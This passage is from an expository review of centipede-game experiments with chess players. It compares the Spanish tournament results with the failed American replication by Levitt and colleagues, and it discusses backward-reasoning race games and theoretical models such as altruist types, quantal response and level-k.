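Researchers can also study beliefs without a growing pot by using the guessing game, also called the beauty contest. Everyone in a group picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so nobody should pick above about 67. If everyone sees that, nobody should pick above about 44, and so on down to 0. Common knowledge of rationality therefore leads everyone to choose 0. Because the prize is fixed, players can't increase their combined winnings by choosing higher numbers.

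Agranov et al. (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, used this game to separate how far people can reason from how far they choose to. They argue that a person's choice depends on how many steps of reasoning the person can do, how many they expect others to do, and what they think someone who doesn't reason at all would pick. By changing what players expected of their opponents, they found that how far people appear to reason depends heavily on how sophisticated they think the others are. This makes the 2009 study's interpretation of the centipede results more plausible, since a student who seems unable to reason far ahead may simply not expect their opponents to do so.

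The guessing game gives less support to the idea that chess masters come close to common knowledge of rationality. In *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares*, Bühren and Frank (2012) ran the game with more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to world-class. Grandmasters chose much as other people do, even when they played only against people of about their own strength. Bühren and Frank conclude that chess players are not more rational than other people in the game theorist's sense, and that their skills are largely specific to chess.

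This result should lower confidence in the explanation offered for the Grandmasters' perfect record. If Grandmasters were almost certain of each other's rationality, and certain that this certainty was shared, they should have chosen numbers close to 0 when they played each other. Two differences between the games might explain why they didn't. Chess trains players to reason backward through a sequence of moves, and the guessing game has no such sequence. Players must also predict the choices of a whole group, so a few careless entrants can make 0 a losing choice. But if a Grandmaster can't count on other Grandmasters to reason to the end in one simple game, he or she has less reason to count on untitled players to do so in another.

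### Chess players are not simply more rational students

The comparison between chess players and students is also weak because nobody assigned people at random to become chess players. Those who travel to tournaments may be more competitive than students to begin with, and they probably differ in age and in how much a few dollars matter to them. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap between 7.5 percent and 61 percent. Chess players stopped early in the laboratory too, which helps to rule out the tournament hall as the whole explanation, but the laboratory games don't remove the other differences between chess players and students.

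Years of chess could also change how people see the centipede game. A player used to a game without joint gains may treat the growing pot as something to win before the other player does. But tournament players also learn to make deals. Levitt and colleagues describe players who agree on a draw before the game when it suits them both, or who arrange to split the prize money 60–40 between winner and loser to limit the risk to each. Someone used to such deals might see the centipede game as another chance for both players to gain.

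It is therefore hard to predict from chess culture alone whether a Grandmaster will stop or pass. The Grandmasters who moved first in the American experiment all passed, so a skill or habit that all Grandmasters share cannot by itself explain the Spanish results.

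## Did the result hold when other researchers tried it?

The Spanish tournament result did not hold in what seems to be the only direct replication. In the spring and summer of 2008, Levitt and colleagues offered the six-node game, with the same payoffs, to chess players at two open tournaments in the United States. Four of the 102 first players (3.9 percent) stopped at node 1, compared with 69 percent in Spain. None of the sixteen Grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

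### The American tournaments

The researchers recruited 206 people at the Chicago Open, held in Wheeling, Illinois, and the World Open in Philadelphia. Anyone who had entered could take part, but the researchers concentrated on highly ranked players. The sample included 26 Grandmasters, 20 International Masters and 61 Masters. The Masters included both FIDE Masters and players with the American federation's Master title. The other 99 people had no title, and 53 of them had ratings below 2,000.

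Partners sat in separate conference rooms in the tournament hotel and never learned each other's identity. Experimenters relayed their decisions by instant message, so the players had no chance to collude. Each player received written instructions and heard an experimenter read from a cue card. Players were told that someone in another room was getting the same instructions and that they would play the game only once. The experimenters assigned roles at random, except that in Chicago they gave Grandmasters the first move more often, to be sure of seeing them make at least one choice.

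Each pair also played two versions of the race to 100, a winner-take-all counting game that tests backward reasoning. The researchers randomised the order of the games, and one of the 103 pairs ran out of time before reaching the centipede game.

The stakes were large enough for the players to take seriously. According to Levitt and colleagues, the average prize for highly rated players at these tournaments was a few hundred dollars, about what it cost them to enter. A player could win $256 in a single centipede game, and the experimenters paid in cash the same day.

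This is how the 102 games went, with the counts worked out from the published stopping rates:

| Node | Who chooses | Games that reached it | Games that ended there | Stopping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 102 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 2 | Second | 98 | 10 | 10.2% |
| 3 | First | 88 | 17 | 19.3% |
| 4 | Second | 71 | 25 | 35.2% |
| 5 | First | 46 | 27 | 58.7% |
| 6 | Second | 19 | 12 | 63.2% |

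In the remaining seven games, both players passed every time. The second players in those games, 37 percent of those who reached node 6, gave up a sure $64 there. Levitt and colleagues suggest that some of them were rewarding a partner who had been generous earlier. But the 37 percent is not a fair estimate of how many chess players would do this, because only second players who had already passed twice could reach node 6. Seven of the 102 second players are known to have been willing to give up the money, and most of the others never faced the choice.

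The Grandmasters kept passing well beyond the first node. Eleven of the sixteen games begun by a Grandmaster reached node 5, where seven of the Grandmasters stopped and took $64. In Spain, no game begun by a Grandmaster, International Master or FIDE Master went past node 3.

Passing also paid far better than it had in Spain. First players who passed at node 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have got by stopping. Seven people raised that average by giving up money at node 6, but it would still have been about $29 if they had all stopped there. First players could come out ahead without meeting an altruist, because nine in ten second players passed at node 2 and a one-in-seven chance of that would have justified the gamble.

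Passing still paid more on average than stopping at every node up to and including the fifth. At node 5, a first player could stop for $64 or pass and earn about $115 on average, although that figure depends entirely on the generosity of the players at node 6.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Across the two experiments, 42 Grandmasters moved first. All 26 who played in Spain stopped at node 1, and all 16 who played in America passed. If location made no difference, any 26 of the 42 would have been equally likely to be the ones who stopped. There are 166,509,721,602 ways to choose 26 people from 42, and only one produces this split, so its probability is about 6 in a trillion (Fisher's exact test).

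The test assumes that the Grandmasters made their choices independently, which may not be quite true. If the first few participants at a tournament told their friends that everyone was stopping at once, the 26 choices would be weaker evidence than they appear to be. But in the data that Causal Methods reproduces, seventeen of the Grandmasters played at Benasque, eight at Sestao and one at León, so gossip would have had to produce the same result at more than one tournament. Leaving out Benasque still gives nine stops out of nine in Spain against none out of sixteen in America, and the probability of that split is about one in two million.

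Samples this small leave some doubt about how often Grandmasters in each country would stop. If American Grandmasters stopped 17 percent of the time, about one in twenty groups of sixteen would include no one who stopped. The true gap could therefore be somewhat smaller than 100 percentage points, but it would still be very large.

A mistake in adding up the results is unlikely too. In the individual records from Spain, all 26 games begun by a Grandmaster ended at node 1, and the average earnings calculated from the American counts in the table match those that Levitt and colleagues report. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) also made their data and code public, as *Replication data for: Checkmate*, so anyone can repeat their analysis.

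The share of Grandmasters who stopped at once was far from 62 percent in both studies, so it would make little sense to pool the results and report that figure. Something about the players or how they played must have differed between the experiments.

### What was different?

The mix of playing strengths doesn't explain the difference. The American sample included more players of ordinary club standard, but weaker players didn't pass more often than stronger ones. None of the 16 Grandmasters or 12 International Masters stopped at the first node, while 2 of the 32 Masters and 2 of the 42 untitled players did. Since no group stopped there more than about 6 percent of the time, no mixture of these groups could come close to 69 percent.

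Nationality alone can't explain the gap either, because Spanish students passed about as readily as American ones. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) finds that the students who played each other in the 2009 laboratory experiment began much as McKelvey and Palfrey's students had. If nationality matters, it must matter mainly among chess players.

Levitt and colleagues found that their chess players behaved almost exactly like ordinary experimental subjects, which takes no theory of chess to explain, so it is the Spanish chess players' behavior that needs a special explanation.

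This weakens Levitt and colleagues' own explanation that tournament players are used to cooperating through agreed draws and shared prizes. These habits could explain the gap only if they were much weaker in Spain, but the evidence for them is anecdotal and doesn't compare the two countries. One might also expect the habits to matter most to titled players, who compete for the larger prizes, yet 23 of the 24 first players in the lowest-rated group also passed at node 1.

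Friendship between particular players can't have produced the American result, because nobody knew who their partner was, but a general goodwill towards other chess players might have. One Grandmaster, who guessed that the person in the other room was also from the tournament, volunteered that he would stop if his opponent were an enemy who would use the money against him. "But this man is my friend," he said. "I can trust him. I will continue." So at least one Grandmaster saw the centipede game as a matter of trust, though we can't tell from his remark what the other fifteen were thinking.

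The players in Spain knew they were facing another chess player, while the Americans had to infer it. This could matter because chess players in the Spanish laboratory stopped less often when they faced students. But the Americans played at a hotel hosting a chess tournament, and Levitt and colleagues think they probably assumed their partners were chess players too. A few of the players who moved first may have doubted this, but nearly all of them would have had to doubt it to account for the whole gap.

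Differences in the wording of the instructions are harder to rule out. Levitt and colleagues followed the Spanish tournament design as closely as they could, but two teams rarely explain a game in exactly the same way. A phrase that suggested a contest, or a worked example that ended early, could have encouraged people to stop. The Spanish students are some evidence against this, because instructions that pushed everyone towards stopping should have affected them too. But students and chess players may have understood the same words differently.

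The most obvious change to the design was the addition of two other games with the same partner. Winning or losing a race to 100 might have changed how a player felt about sharing a pot with that opponent. But the order was random, so about half the pairs played the centipede game first, before the experimenters had mentioned any other game. In that half, one of 52 games (1.9 percent) ended at node 1, and 7.7 percent ended at node 2. Three of the other 50 games ended at node 1, so playing the race first did not cause the high rate of passing. Since nobody knew at the outset how many games there would be, a suspicious player might still have guessed that more were coming and passed to earn some goodwill, but it seems unlikely that almost everyone did this.

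Another possibility is that players in the two countries had different expectations of each other, and that both groups were roughly right. The chance that a second player would pass at node 2 was perhaps 31 percent in Spain and 90 percent in America. A cautious first player would be tempted to pass only if that chance were at least one in three, and so should stop in Spain and pass in America. The same Grandmaster could do both without making a mistake or becoming more or less generous.

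An advantage of this account is that a fairly modest difference in expectations could produce a very large difference in play. But it doesn't explain where the expectations came from. Everyone at the tournaments played the game only once, so they would have had to form their expectations elsewhere, such as from how people in their chess circles usually treat one another. The account also fits the Spanish Grandmasters only if they were all fairly averse to risk or all overly pessimistic about their opponents. Researchers could test it directly by asking players to predict their opponent's next move before making their own choice.

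The data rule out playing strength and the order of the games as explanations, and they make nationality by itself unlikely. Differences in instructions, local chess culture and what players expected of each other all remain possible. The two experiments can't separate these because each team worked in only one country.

### Tests on other expert players

Experiments with other games might show which of the two results is closer to how expert players usually behave. *GO figure* (Baghestanian and Frey, 2016) studied professional players of Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. Like chess, Go rewards looking ahead, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

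Their Go players each took part in several games once, including the centipede game, the Traveler's Dilemma and Matching Pennies. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each name an amount of money and both receive the lower one, except that whoever named less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each player has a reason to undercut the other slightly, and in standard theory, repeating that reasoning leads to the lowest amount allowed, much as working backward in the centipede game leads to node 1. In Matching Pennies, the players have opposed interests and gain nothing by cooperating.

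Baghestanian and Frey separately measured what they call strategic skill and analytic skill. Players with more strategic skill were more likely to play the Nash equilibrium, while those with more analytic skill cooperated more, even when cooperating went against their own interest.

The first finding fits the Spanish result, and the second fits the American one. If the same holds for chess, a Grandmaster title may be a poor guide to how someone plays the centipede game, because a person probably needs both abilities to earn one. That would help explain why titles made so little difference in America. It does much less to explain the contrast between the Grandmasters in the two countries, since there is no reason to think that the strategic ones were all in Spain and the analytic ones all in America. The results also describe tendencies within a group of professionals and don't show that experts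 always stop at once.

In Bühren and Frank's guessing-game experiment, Grandmasters chose much as other people do. This is closer to the American result, but it is only indirect evidence about the centipede game. Together, the Go and guessing-game studies give no strong reason to expect any group of experts to stop every time.

The two research teams had disagreed before. In an earlier study, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that professionals play minimax in the laboratory, meaning that they limit the worst an opponent can do to them, which often requires being unpredictable. Levitt and co-authors repeated that study too and found little evidence that real-world experience carried over to the laboratory. FORRT's *Experientia Docet*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their replication as failed.

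A second failed replication is a reason for some extra caution about claims that professional skill transfers to economic games, but it is only weak evidence about which centipede result is correct. Levitt was involved in both replications, so they are not fully independent, and a difference in how the two teams run experiments could have affected both.

### How much has anyone replicated?

The direct evidence on chess players in the centipede game comes from two tournament experiments, one in each country, with 313 games in total. Causal Methods reanalyzes the Spanish data but adds no new games. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists many works that cite Levitt and colleagues. Judging by their titles, none seems to be another centipede experiment with chess players or a reply from Palacios-Huerta and Volij. In their literature review, Iriberri and colleagues describe the two chess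 studies one after the other but don't discuss why the Grandmasters behaved so differently.

A third tournament experiment would be especially useful if a single team ran it in both countries, with the same instructions and the same information about opponents. If Spanish players again stopped and American players again passed, the difference would probably come from the players. If the gap disappeared, it more likely came from how the original teams presented the game.

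Levitt and colleagues state that they were replicating only the tournament experiment from the 2009 study, not the laboratory one. Their American results therefore don't contradict the laboratory finding that chess players stop less often against students than against each other.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij report that chess players who faced each other in the laboratory converged rapidly on stopping at node 1. The American tournament results raise a question about this finding. If American players started out in the laboratory as they did at the tournaments, they would find that passing at node 1 earned them about eleven times as much as stopping, so experience would give them little reason to change. If they still began stopping at node 1 within a few games, that would be good evidence that chess players bring something unusual to the game. If they moved towards node 1 as slowly as McKelvey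 and Palfrey's students did, the rapid convergence in Spain would seem specific to the players in that study.

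## Do people who can reason backwards stop sooner?

Levitt and colleagues' American experiment also included the race to 100, which helps to separate players who miss the argument for stopping in the centipede game from those who see it and pass anyway. A player who works out the race by reasoning backwards has every reason to act on the result, so the researchers could check whether the players who reasoned well in the race were the ones who stopped early in the centipede game.

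It is hard to get the same information by changing the centipede game itself. In 1996 Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tried a version in which the pot never grows, so stopping early wastes nothing. But Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov point out in *Experience and insight in the Race game* (2010) that the split in that version becomes more unequal as play goes on, so a player who cares about fairness still has a reason to prefer one ending to another.

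### The winning numbers

In the race to 100, the total starts at zero and two players take turns adding a whole number to it. Whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10, and the other player gets nothing. Players can add 1 to 9 in one version and 1 to 10 in the other.

In the 1-to-9 version, a player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99, within reach of 100. By the same argument, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on back to 10. The first player can't reach 10 in one move, but the second player can always reach it on the next by answering *x* with 10 − *x*. Repeating that reply takes the second player to 20, 30 and so on up to 100.

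In the 1-to-10 version, a player can always answer *x* with 11 − *x*, so the winning numbers are 11 apart. Counting back from 100 gives 89, 78, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. Here the first player can force a win by starting with 1.

The strategy works against any opponent, so it doesn't matter what a player believes about the other's intelligence or generosity. This also makes the race easier than the centipede game in one respect, because, as Levitt and colleagues note, players only have to think back over their own moves, without working out the opponent's best one. For this reason Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach, in *Exploring the capability to reason backwards*, call the skill "backward analysis" rather than backward induction. Someone could be excellent at it and still be poor at forming the layers of expectation about another person that the centipede argument requires.

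### How the chess players did

Levitt and colleagues count a race as solved from the point where one player reaches a winning number and never misses another. In the 1-to-9 version, 57.3 percent of pairs solved it at the earliest point, 10. In the 1-to-10 version, only 12.6 percent did so, and about two thirds of the games were not solved before 78.

The table shows how often players solved the race at their first chance to reach a winning number. The overall rate for the 1-to-9 version is lower than 57.3 percent because, when the second player missed the chance, the first player then got one and usually missed it too.

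| Player | Solved 1-to-9 at first chance | Solved 1-to-10 at first chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 8 of 16 (50%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| International Master | 4 of 12 (33%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Master | 19 of 45 (42%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| No title, rated above 2,000 | 15 of 42 (36%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| No title, rated below 2,000 | 16 of 43 (37%) | 5 of 51 (10%) |
| All players | 62 of 158 (39%) | 19 of 193 (10%) |

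Grandmasters did best in both versions, but not by much, and their lead in the harder one is significant only at the 10 percent level. Four in five of them missed the first chance to win, though a child could learn the winning strategy in a few minutes. Even at 89, where the opponent's next move cannot reach 100, 15 of the 61 players who could still have solved the race failed to do so. This makes it harder to believe that backward induction is "second nature" to chess experts, at least away from the chessboard. Levitt and colleagues connect the result with the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess players have trouble applying their skills in unfamiliar settings.

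The two versions have the same logic, so the large difference in results probably comes from the numbers. A player who sees an opponent leave the total at 60, 70 and 80 gets a strong hint, but 56, 67 and 78 have no obvious pattern. Some players may also have chosen to reach 10 just because it is a round number. Solving the 1-to-9 version is therefore weaker evidence of backward reasoning than solving the other version.

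Practice on the easier version seemed to help with the harder one. Of the 51 pairs who had already played 1-to-9, 15 solved 1-to-10 by the second winning number, compared with 7 of the 51 who played 1-to-10 first. Levitt and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01, although a simple comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.05. Pairs who played 1-to-10 first did slightly worse on 1-to-9 than pairs who started with it.

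Playing the centipede game first may also have made the races harder to solve. About 20 percent of pairs solved the 1-to-10 race on the first move if they played the races first, compared with 6 percent if they played the centipede game first. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game put players in a cooperative frame of mind, which made it harder to see the race as a problem to solve from the end. They also say the players may have been tired.

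### The same people in both games

In both races, fifteen players took every winning number they could. If people passed in the centipede game because they couldn't reason backwards, these fifteen should have stopped early. Ten of them moved first, and none of the ten stopped at node 1.

The next table groups everyone by how well they did in the races. The groups faced different mixes of early and late nodes, so the last column shows how many times each group would have stopped if its members had stopped at the average rate for each node they reached. In the table, "Early" means before the last winning number below 100, which was 90 or 89.

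| Performance in the races | Players | Stops at node 1 | Stops at all nodes | Stops at average rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in either race | 15 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 32 (16%) | 7 |
| Some mistakes, but solved one race on the first move or both early | 66 | 0 of 17 | 37 of 130 (28%) | 30 |
| Solved one race early | 36 | 2 of 20 | 25 of 78 (32%) | 18 |
| Solved neither race early | 87 | 2 of 55 | 28 of 184 (15%) | 40 |

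The perfect players stopped at about 16 percent of their opportunities (17 percent in the paper's text), almost the same as the players who showed no skill. Levitt and colleagues conclude that stopping in the centipede game is not systematically related to the ability to reason backwards, and that researchers should not use one to measure the other.

Ten first moves are enough to rule out a very strong relationship. If perfect reasoners stopped at node 1 as often as the Spanish chess players, 69 percent of the time, the chance of ten passes in a row would be about 8 in a million. But if they stopped 25 percent of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 18. Almost nobody in America stopped at node 1, so there was also little early stopping that skill could explain.

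The races are also a rough measure of skill. A first player whose opponent played the 1-to-9 race perfectly never had a chance to reach a winning number, so could show skill only in the harder race. This may be why 55 of the 87 players in the bottom group were first players. Some of them could probably reason backwards, and misclassifying them would hide part of any real relationship between that ability and stopping sooner.

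The counts contain a hint that people who can reason backwards stop sooner. The bottom group stopped 28 times, when average rates would give about 40, while the other three groups together stopped 67 times instead of about 55. The gap is absent at node 1 and appears at every later node. At node 3, for example, 12 of the 42 players with some skill stopped, compared with 5 of the 46 with none. At node 5, 16 of 22 stopped, compared with 11 of 24. A test that compares players only with others at the same node gives a p-value of about 0.001.

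That test deserves some caution because it groups the perfect players with the merely decent ones, a choice made after seeing the results. The order of the games could also explain the result. Pairs who began with the centipede game did worse at the harder race, and Levitt and colleagues report in a footnote that 77 percent of these pairs reached node 5, compared with 45 percent of all pairs. That figure fits badly with their statement that order made no difference to centipede play, but if it is right, starting with the centipede game could have produced both more passing and worse race results. It still seems too strong to say that skill has nothing to do with stopping, but the American data do show that skill in the race didn't make people stop at the first node.

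### How people learn to reason backwards

The chess players played each race only once, so their results show how well they handled a new problem, not how well they could have learned to solve it. Gneezy and colleagues studied learning by having 72 people play a shorter race in fixed pairs for twenty rounds. A marker started at position 1, players took turns moving it forward one to three places, and whoever reached 15 won. The winning strategy is to land on 3, 7 and 11.

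On the first move, 59 percent of those players chose wrong, barely better than the 67 percent expected from guessing. Over all twenty rounds, they missed the number 3 in 33 percent of their chances, 7 in 21 percent and 11 in 5 percent, and they never missed 15. In the last round, they made one error in 145 moves.

In a separate group of sixteen who talked aloud as they played, all but one made the first move just to see what would happen. Players began to understand the game when they got stuck at 11 and realised that every move from there loses. They then worked out the same about 7, and usually about 3 some rounds later. Even after they knew the answer, they kept retracing the whole line of play to the end to make sure, whereas someone using textbook backward induction would settle the last step once and not revisit it.

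They could also use the method in a different game. Fifty-two of the 72 then played a race to 17 with moves of up to four places, where the old winning numbers are useless. They missed the first winning number 33 percent of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 52 percent in the first ten rounds of the original game.

Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler (2010), in *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, tested whether an easy race prepares people for a harder one. Two players took turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total, and the first to reach the target, either 6 or 21, won. The second player can win by landing on multiples of three. According to *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), an economist's blog post, second players who began with the game of 6 played 37 percent of their games of 21 perfectly, compared with 21 percent for those who began with the game of 21. The chess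 players also did better at the harder race after the easier one.

Children learn this kind of reasoning as they grow up. Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested people aged 6 to 23 in races against a computer and found that performance improved with age. They also describe a study by Burks and colleagues of 1,000 trainee truck drivers. The trainees who did better at a race game had higher IQ scores, were more patient and were more willing to take calculated risks. If the link with risk-taking holds for chess players, it could help explain why good reasoners don't stop first, since passing at node 1 is a calculated risk.

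Reasoning plays a larger role in bargaining experiments. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) had people bargain for up to three rounds. The first offer predicted by backward induction was $1.25, and an equal split was $2.50. People offered an average of $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to robots that they knew would play the equilibrium. Nobody has to be fair to a robot, so generosity and doubts about the opponent can explain only 27 cents of the 86-cent gap between $2.11 and $1.25. After a lesson in backward induction, offers to robots fell to $1.22.

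Johnson and colleagues hid the amounts at stake in each round on a computer screen and recorded which ones people looked up. People who had not been taught backward induction did not look at the amounts in the order, or for as long, as it requires. So most of them had never made the backward argument, rather than having considered and rejected it. But knowing the argument did not settle how people played against each other. When trained people bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

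### Gambling on a weak opponent

A player who can reason backwards may also use that skill to profit from someone who can't. Rampal (2020) tested this in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* with a game called Avoid 9. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the first player just removed.

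Before each game, both players said whether they wanted to move first or second, and the computer carried out one of the two choices at random. Winning after moving second earned 200 points, winning after moving first earned 500, and losing earned 50. Moving second is safe, and moving first earns more only if the opponent blunders. If the chance of a blunder is *p*, moving first is better on average when 500*p* + 50(1 − *p*) > 200, which means *p* is above 1/3.

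In the first experiment, 74 students played twelve practice rounds against each other. The share who asked to move first fell from 78 percent to 3 percent as they discovered the safe strategy. Rampal then mixed them with 80 newcomers and told everyone whether their opponent was experienced. The experienced players were much more likely to ask to move first against a newcomer than against another experienced player. A first player can gain only from the opponent's mistake, so the experienced players were trying to exploit newcomers rather than be kind to them. Experienced first players won all 15 games in which an opponent gave them a winning position.

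In the second experiment, nobody learned how experienced the opponent was. The 48 experienced players could see only how the opponent had just done in a similar game against a computer that never made a mistake. They took the risky first place more often when the opponent had lost that game. They seem to have used that single result to judge how far ahead the opponent could see.

Mistakes became rarer as the box emptied, as they did near the end of the race in the study by Gneezy and colleagues. Rampal explains both findings with a model in which players see only a limited number of moves ahead and are unsure how far their opponents see. This model fitted the data from the first experiment clearly better than a level-k model, in which each player assumes that the opponent reasons one step less deeply. Its advantage over quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone makes errors but less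 often when an error would lose them more, was much less certain (one-tailed p = 0.08).

Rampal presents these experiments as a partial reconciliation of the two chess studies. They support the Spanish laboratory finding that chess players stop less often against students, because skilled players abandoned the safe choice when they thought the opponent was weak, with no altruism involved. They are less useful for explaining the American tournaments, where most players probably assumed they faced another chess player. In Avoid 9, a gamble on the opponent succeeds only if the opponent blunders, whereas in the centipede game it can also succeed against an expert who is gambling too.

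## Why do capable players keep passing?

The American chess players who made no mistakes in the races still passed at node 1, so backward induction must leave out something they expected of their opponents or wanted besides money. Economists have proposed four main explanations. Players may think their opponent could be an altruist, allow for other people's mistakes, believe that their opponents think fewer steps ahead, or care how much the other player gets. All four explanations predict passing in the six-node game, but they differ on where play should stop and what should happen when the pot doesn't grow.

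### A few players who always pass

In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that selfish players can cooperate for most of a game with a known end if each sees a small chance that the other is not purely selfish. McKelvey and Palfrey used this idea to explain their own centipede results. According to Iriberri and colleagues, the pair assumed that 5 percent of people pass at every node and allowed for some noise in choices and beliefs.

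In a simplified version without the noise, 5 percent of players are altruists who always pass, and the rest want only money. Everyone knows these shares, but nobody can tell which kind of player they are facing.

A selfish second player stops at node 6, so a first player who passes at node 5 gets $256 only if the second player is an altruist. By the one-in-seven rule, a selfish first player should pass there only if the second player has at least a one-in-seven chance of being an altruist. That chance starts at one in twenty, so the decision depends on whether the second player's earlier passes have raised it enough.

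If every selfish second player stopped at node 4, only altruists would pass there, so the first player would pass at node 5. A selfish second player would then do better to pass at node 4 and take $128 at node 6. But if all selfish second players passed at node 4, a pass there would not help the first player tell them from altruists. Selfish first players would then stop at node 5, and passing at node 4 would lose money on average.

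In equilibrium, selfish second players pass at node 4 just often enough that one in seven of the second players who pass is an altruist. Out of 1,000 second players, 50 are altruists, so 350 (35 percent) must pass, including 300 of the 950 selfish ones. First players pass at node 5 one time in seven, which leaves a selfish second player indifferent between stopping and passing at node 4.

The first three nodes are simpler:

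- At node 3, a selfish first player can stop for $16. Passing brings $8 with probability 0.65 and a position worth $64 with probability 0.35, which averages $27.60.
- At node 2, a selfish second player can stop for $8, or pass and get the chance to take $32 at node 4, because nobody stops at node 3.
- At node 1, a selfish first player can stop for $4, or pass and reach node 3 for certain, where the average is $27.60.

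Everyone passes at the first three nodes. The game ends at node 4 in 65 percent of cases, at node 5 in 30 percent and at node 6 in 4.3 percent. In the remaining 0.7 percent, both players pass throughout.

The model predicts passing even when far fewer than 5 percent of players are altruists. As long as more than 1 player in 343 is an altruist, selfish first players always pass at node 1. So few altruists are enough because selfish players imitate them and do most of the passing.

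This explanation suits capable players well because they don't have to make mistakes or be generous themselves. But it predicts a sudden change at node 4 that didn't appear in the American tournaments, where 30 percent of the games ended at the first three nodes. Seven of the nineteen second players who reached node 6 passed there, while the model predicts about one in seven. If the model were right, at least seven would pass by chance about once in 80 tries.

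In 1996, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey ran a centipede game with a constant pot. This is a harder test of McKelvey and Palfrey's altruist explanation, because passing can't increase the total. According to Iriberri and colleagues, fewer than half of the first-round games ended at node 1, and the researchers found no sign of people who always pass. McKelvey and Palfrey rejected the altruist explanation again in 1998, in favour of one based on errors.

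### Mistakes, and allowing for other people's mistakes

That explanation is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. Each player also knows how often the others make mistakes and takes this into account.

In the usual version for sequential games, if passing at a node is worth *P* on average and stopping is worth *S*, then

probability of passing ÷ probability of stopping = e^(λ(*P* − *S*)).

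The number λ measures how carefully people choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach the standard equilibrium.

Suppose λ is 0.05 per dollar, so that an extra $20 multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. At node 6, stopping pays the second player $64 more than passing, so she passes only 4 percent of the time. That gives the first player a chance at $256, which raises the average value of passing at node 5 to about $41. Stopping there pays $64, so he passes 24 percent of the time. This makes passing at node 4 worth about $42 to the second player, compared with $32 for stopping. Passing is also the better choice at nodes 1 to 3. A player who never makes mistakes should therefore pass at the first four nodes, because other players sometimes pass by mistake later.

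The table compares the two models with the American tournaments that Levitt and colleagues ran. For each node, it gives the share of games that ended there among those that reached it.

| Node | 5 percent altruists | Quantal response, λ = 0.05 | American chess players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 24% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 65% | 38% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 86% | 76% | 58.7% |
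| 6 | 86% | 96% | 63.2% |

Quantal response captures the gradual rise from node 3 onward better than the altruist model, but it predicts far too many stops at node 1, where the predicted rate stays above 20 percent whatever the value of λ. It also predicts too few passes at node 6. A lower λ would produce more, but this would mean that chess players often choose $64 over $128 by accident. It seems more likely that those who passed at node 6 meant to.

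### Opponents who think fewer steps ahead

In the level-k model, players are rational but have simple beliefs about their opponent. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the version that Iriberri and colleagues use, a level-0 player picks one of four plans with equal probability: stop at the first, second or third opportunity, or always pass. Against such an opponent, a first player in the chess experiments' game would average $4 by stopping at node 1, $12.50 by planning to stop at node 3, $34.50 by planning to stop at node 5, and $74.50 by always passing. A level-1 first player therefore always passes. Working out each further reply gives the following plans:

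| Level | First player's plan | Second player's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always pass | Stop at node 6 |
| 2 | Stop at node 5 | Stop at node 6 |
| 3 | Stop at node 5 | Stop at node 4 |
| 4 | Stop at node 3 | Stop at node 4 |
| 5 | Stop at node 3 | Stop at node 2 |
| 6 | Stop at node 1 | Stop at node 2 |

A first player stops at node 1 only at level 6 or higher. Iriberri and colleagues considered only levels 1 to 3 because earlier experiments had found that these account for most behaviour. Even a player who can follow all six steps should plan to stop at node 5 if they expect the opponent to wait until node 6 to stop.

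The level-k model is harder to reconcile with the play of the Spanish Grandmasters, who would all have to be at level 6 or higher. Level 0 in the guessing game usually means an average guess of 50, so a level-6 player would choose about 4, but Grandmasters chose much as other people do. The model can't explain the Americans who passed at node 6 either, since any second player above level 0 stops there.

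Cognitive hierarchy models assume that players expect opponents from all lower levels, not only the level just below their own. A level-3 player, for example, expects a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2. In the dynamic version that Hu and colleagues test, players also revise this belief as they watch the opponent move. If the opponent passes at node 2, the player thinks the opponent is less likely to be a type that tends to stop early.

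### Treating every node alike

Players may also fail to distinguish between an opponent's early and late choices. In Philippe Jehiel's 2005 model, players group the opponent's nodes together and assume the same chance of a pass at each. Suppose second players always pass at nodes 2 and 4 and stop at node 6. A first player who has watched many such games and groups these nodes together will see passes two thirds of the time. At node 5, they will therefore expect a two-thirds chance of a pass at node 6, even though second players always stop there.

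*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that this mistake can persist, even though we might expect players who make it to lose money and learn better. In the paper's model, a way of reasoning spreads when the players who use it earn more. Players who lump nodes together can enter a population of correct reasoners and then coexist with them.

A related idea restricts players' actions rather than their beliefs. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, defines a "simple Nash equilibrium", in which each player chooses a single probability of passing and uses it at every node. In his three-node example, the first player moves at nodes 1 and 3, and the second player moves at node 2. The first player gets 2 if the game stops at node 1, 1 if it stops at node 2, 4 if it stops at node 3, and 3 if both players always pass.

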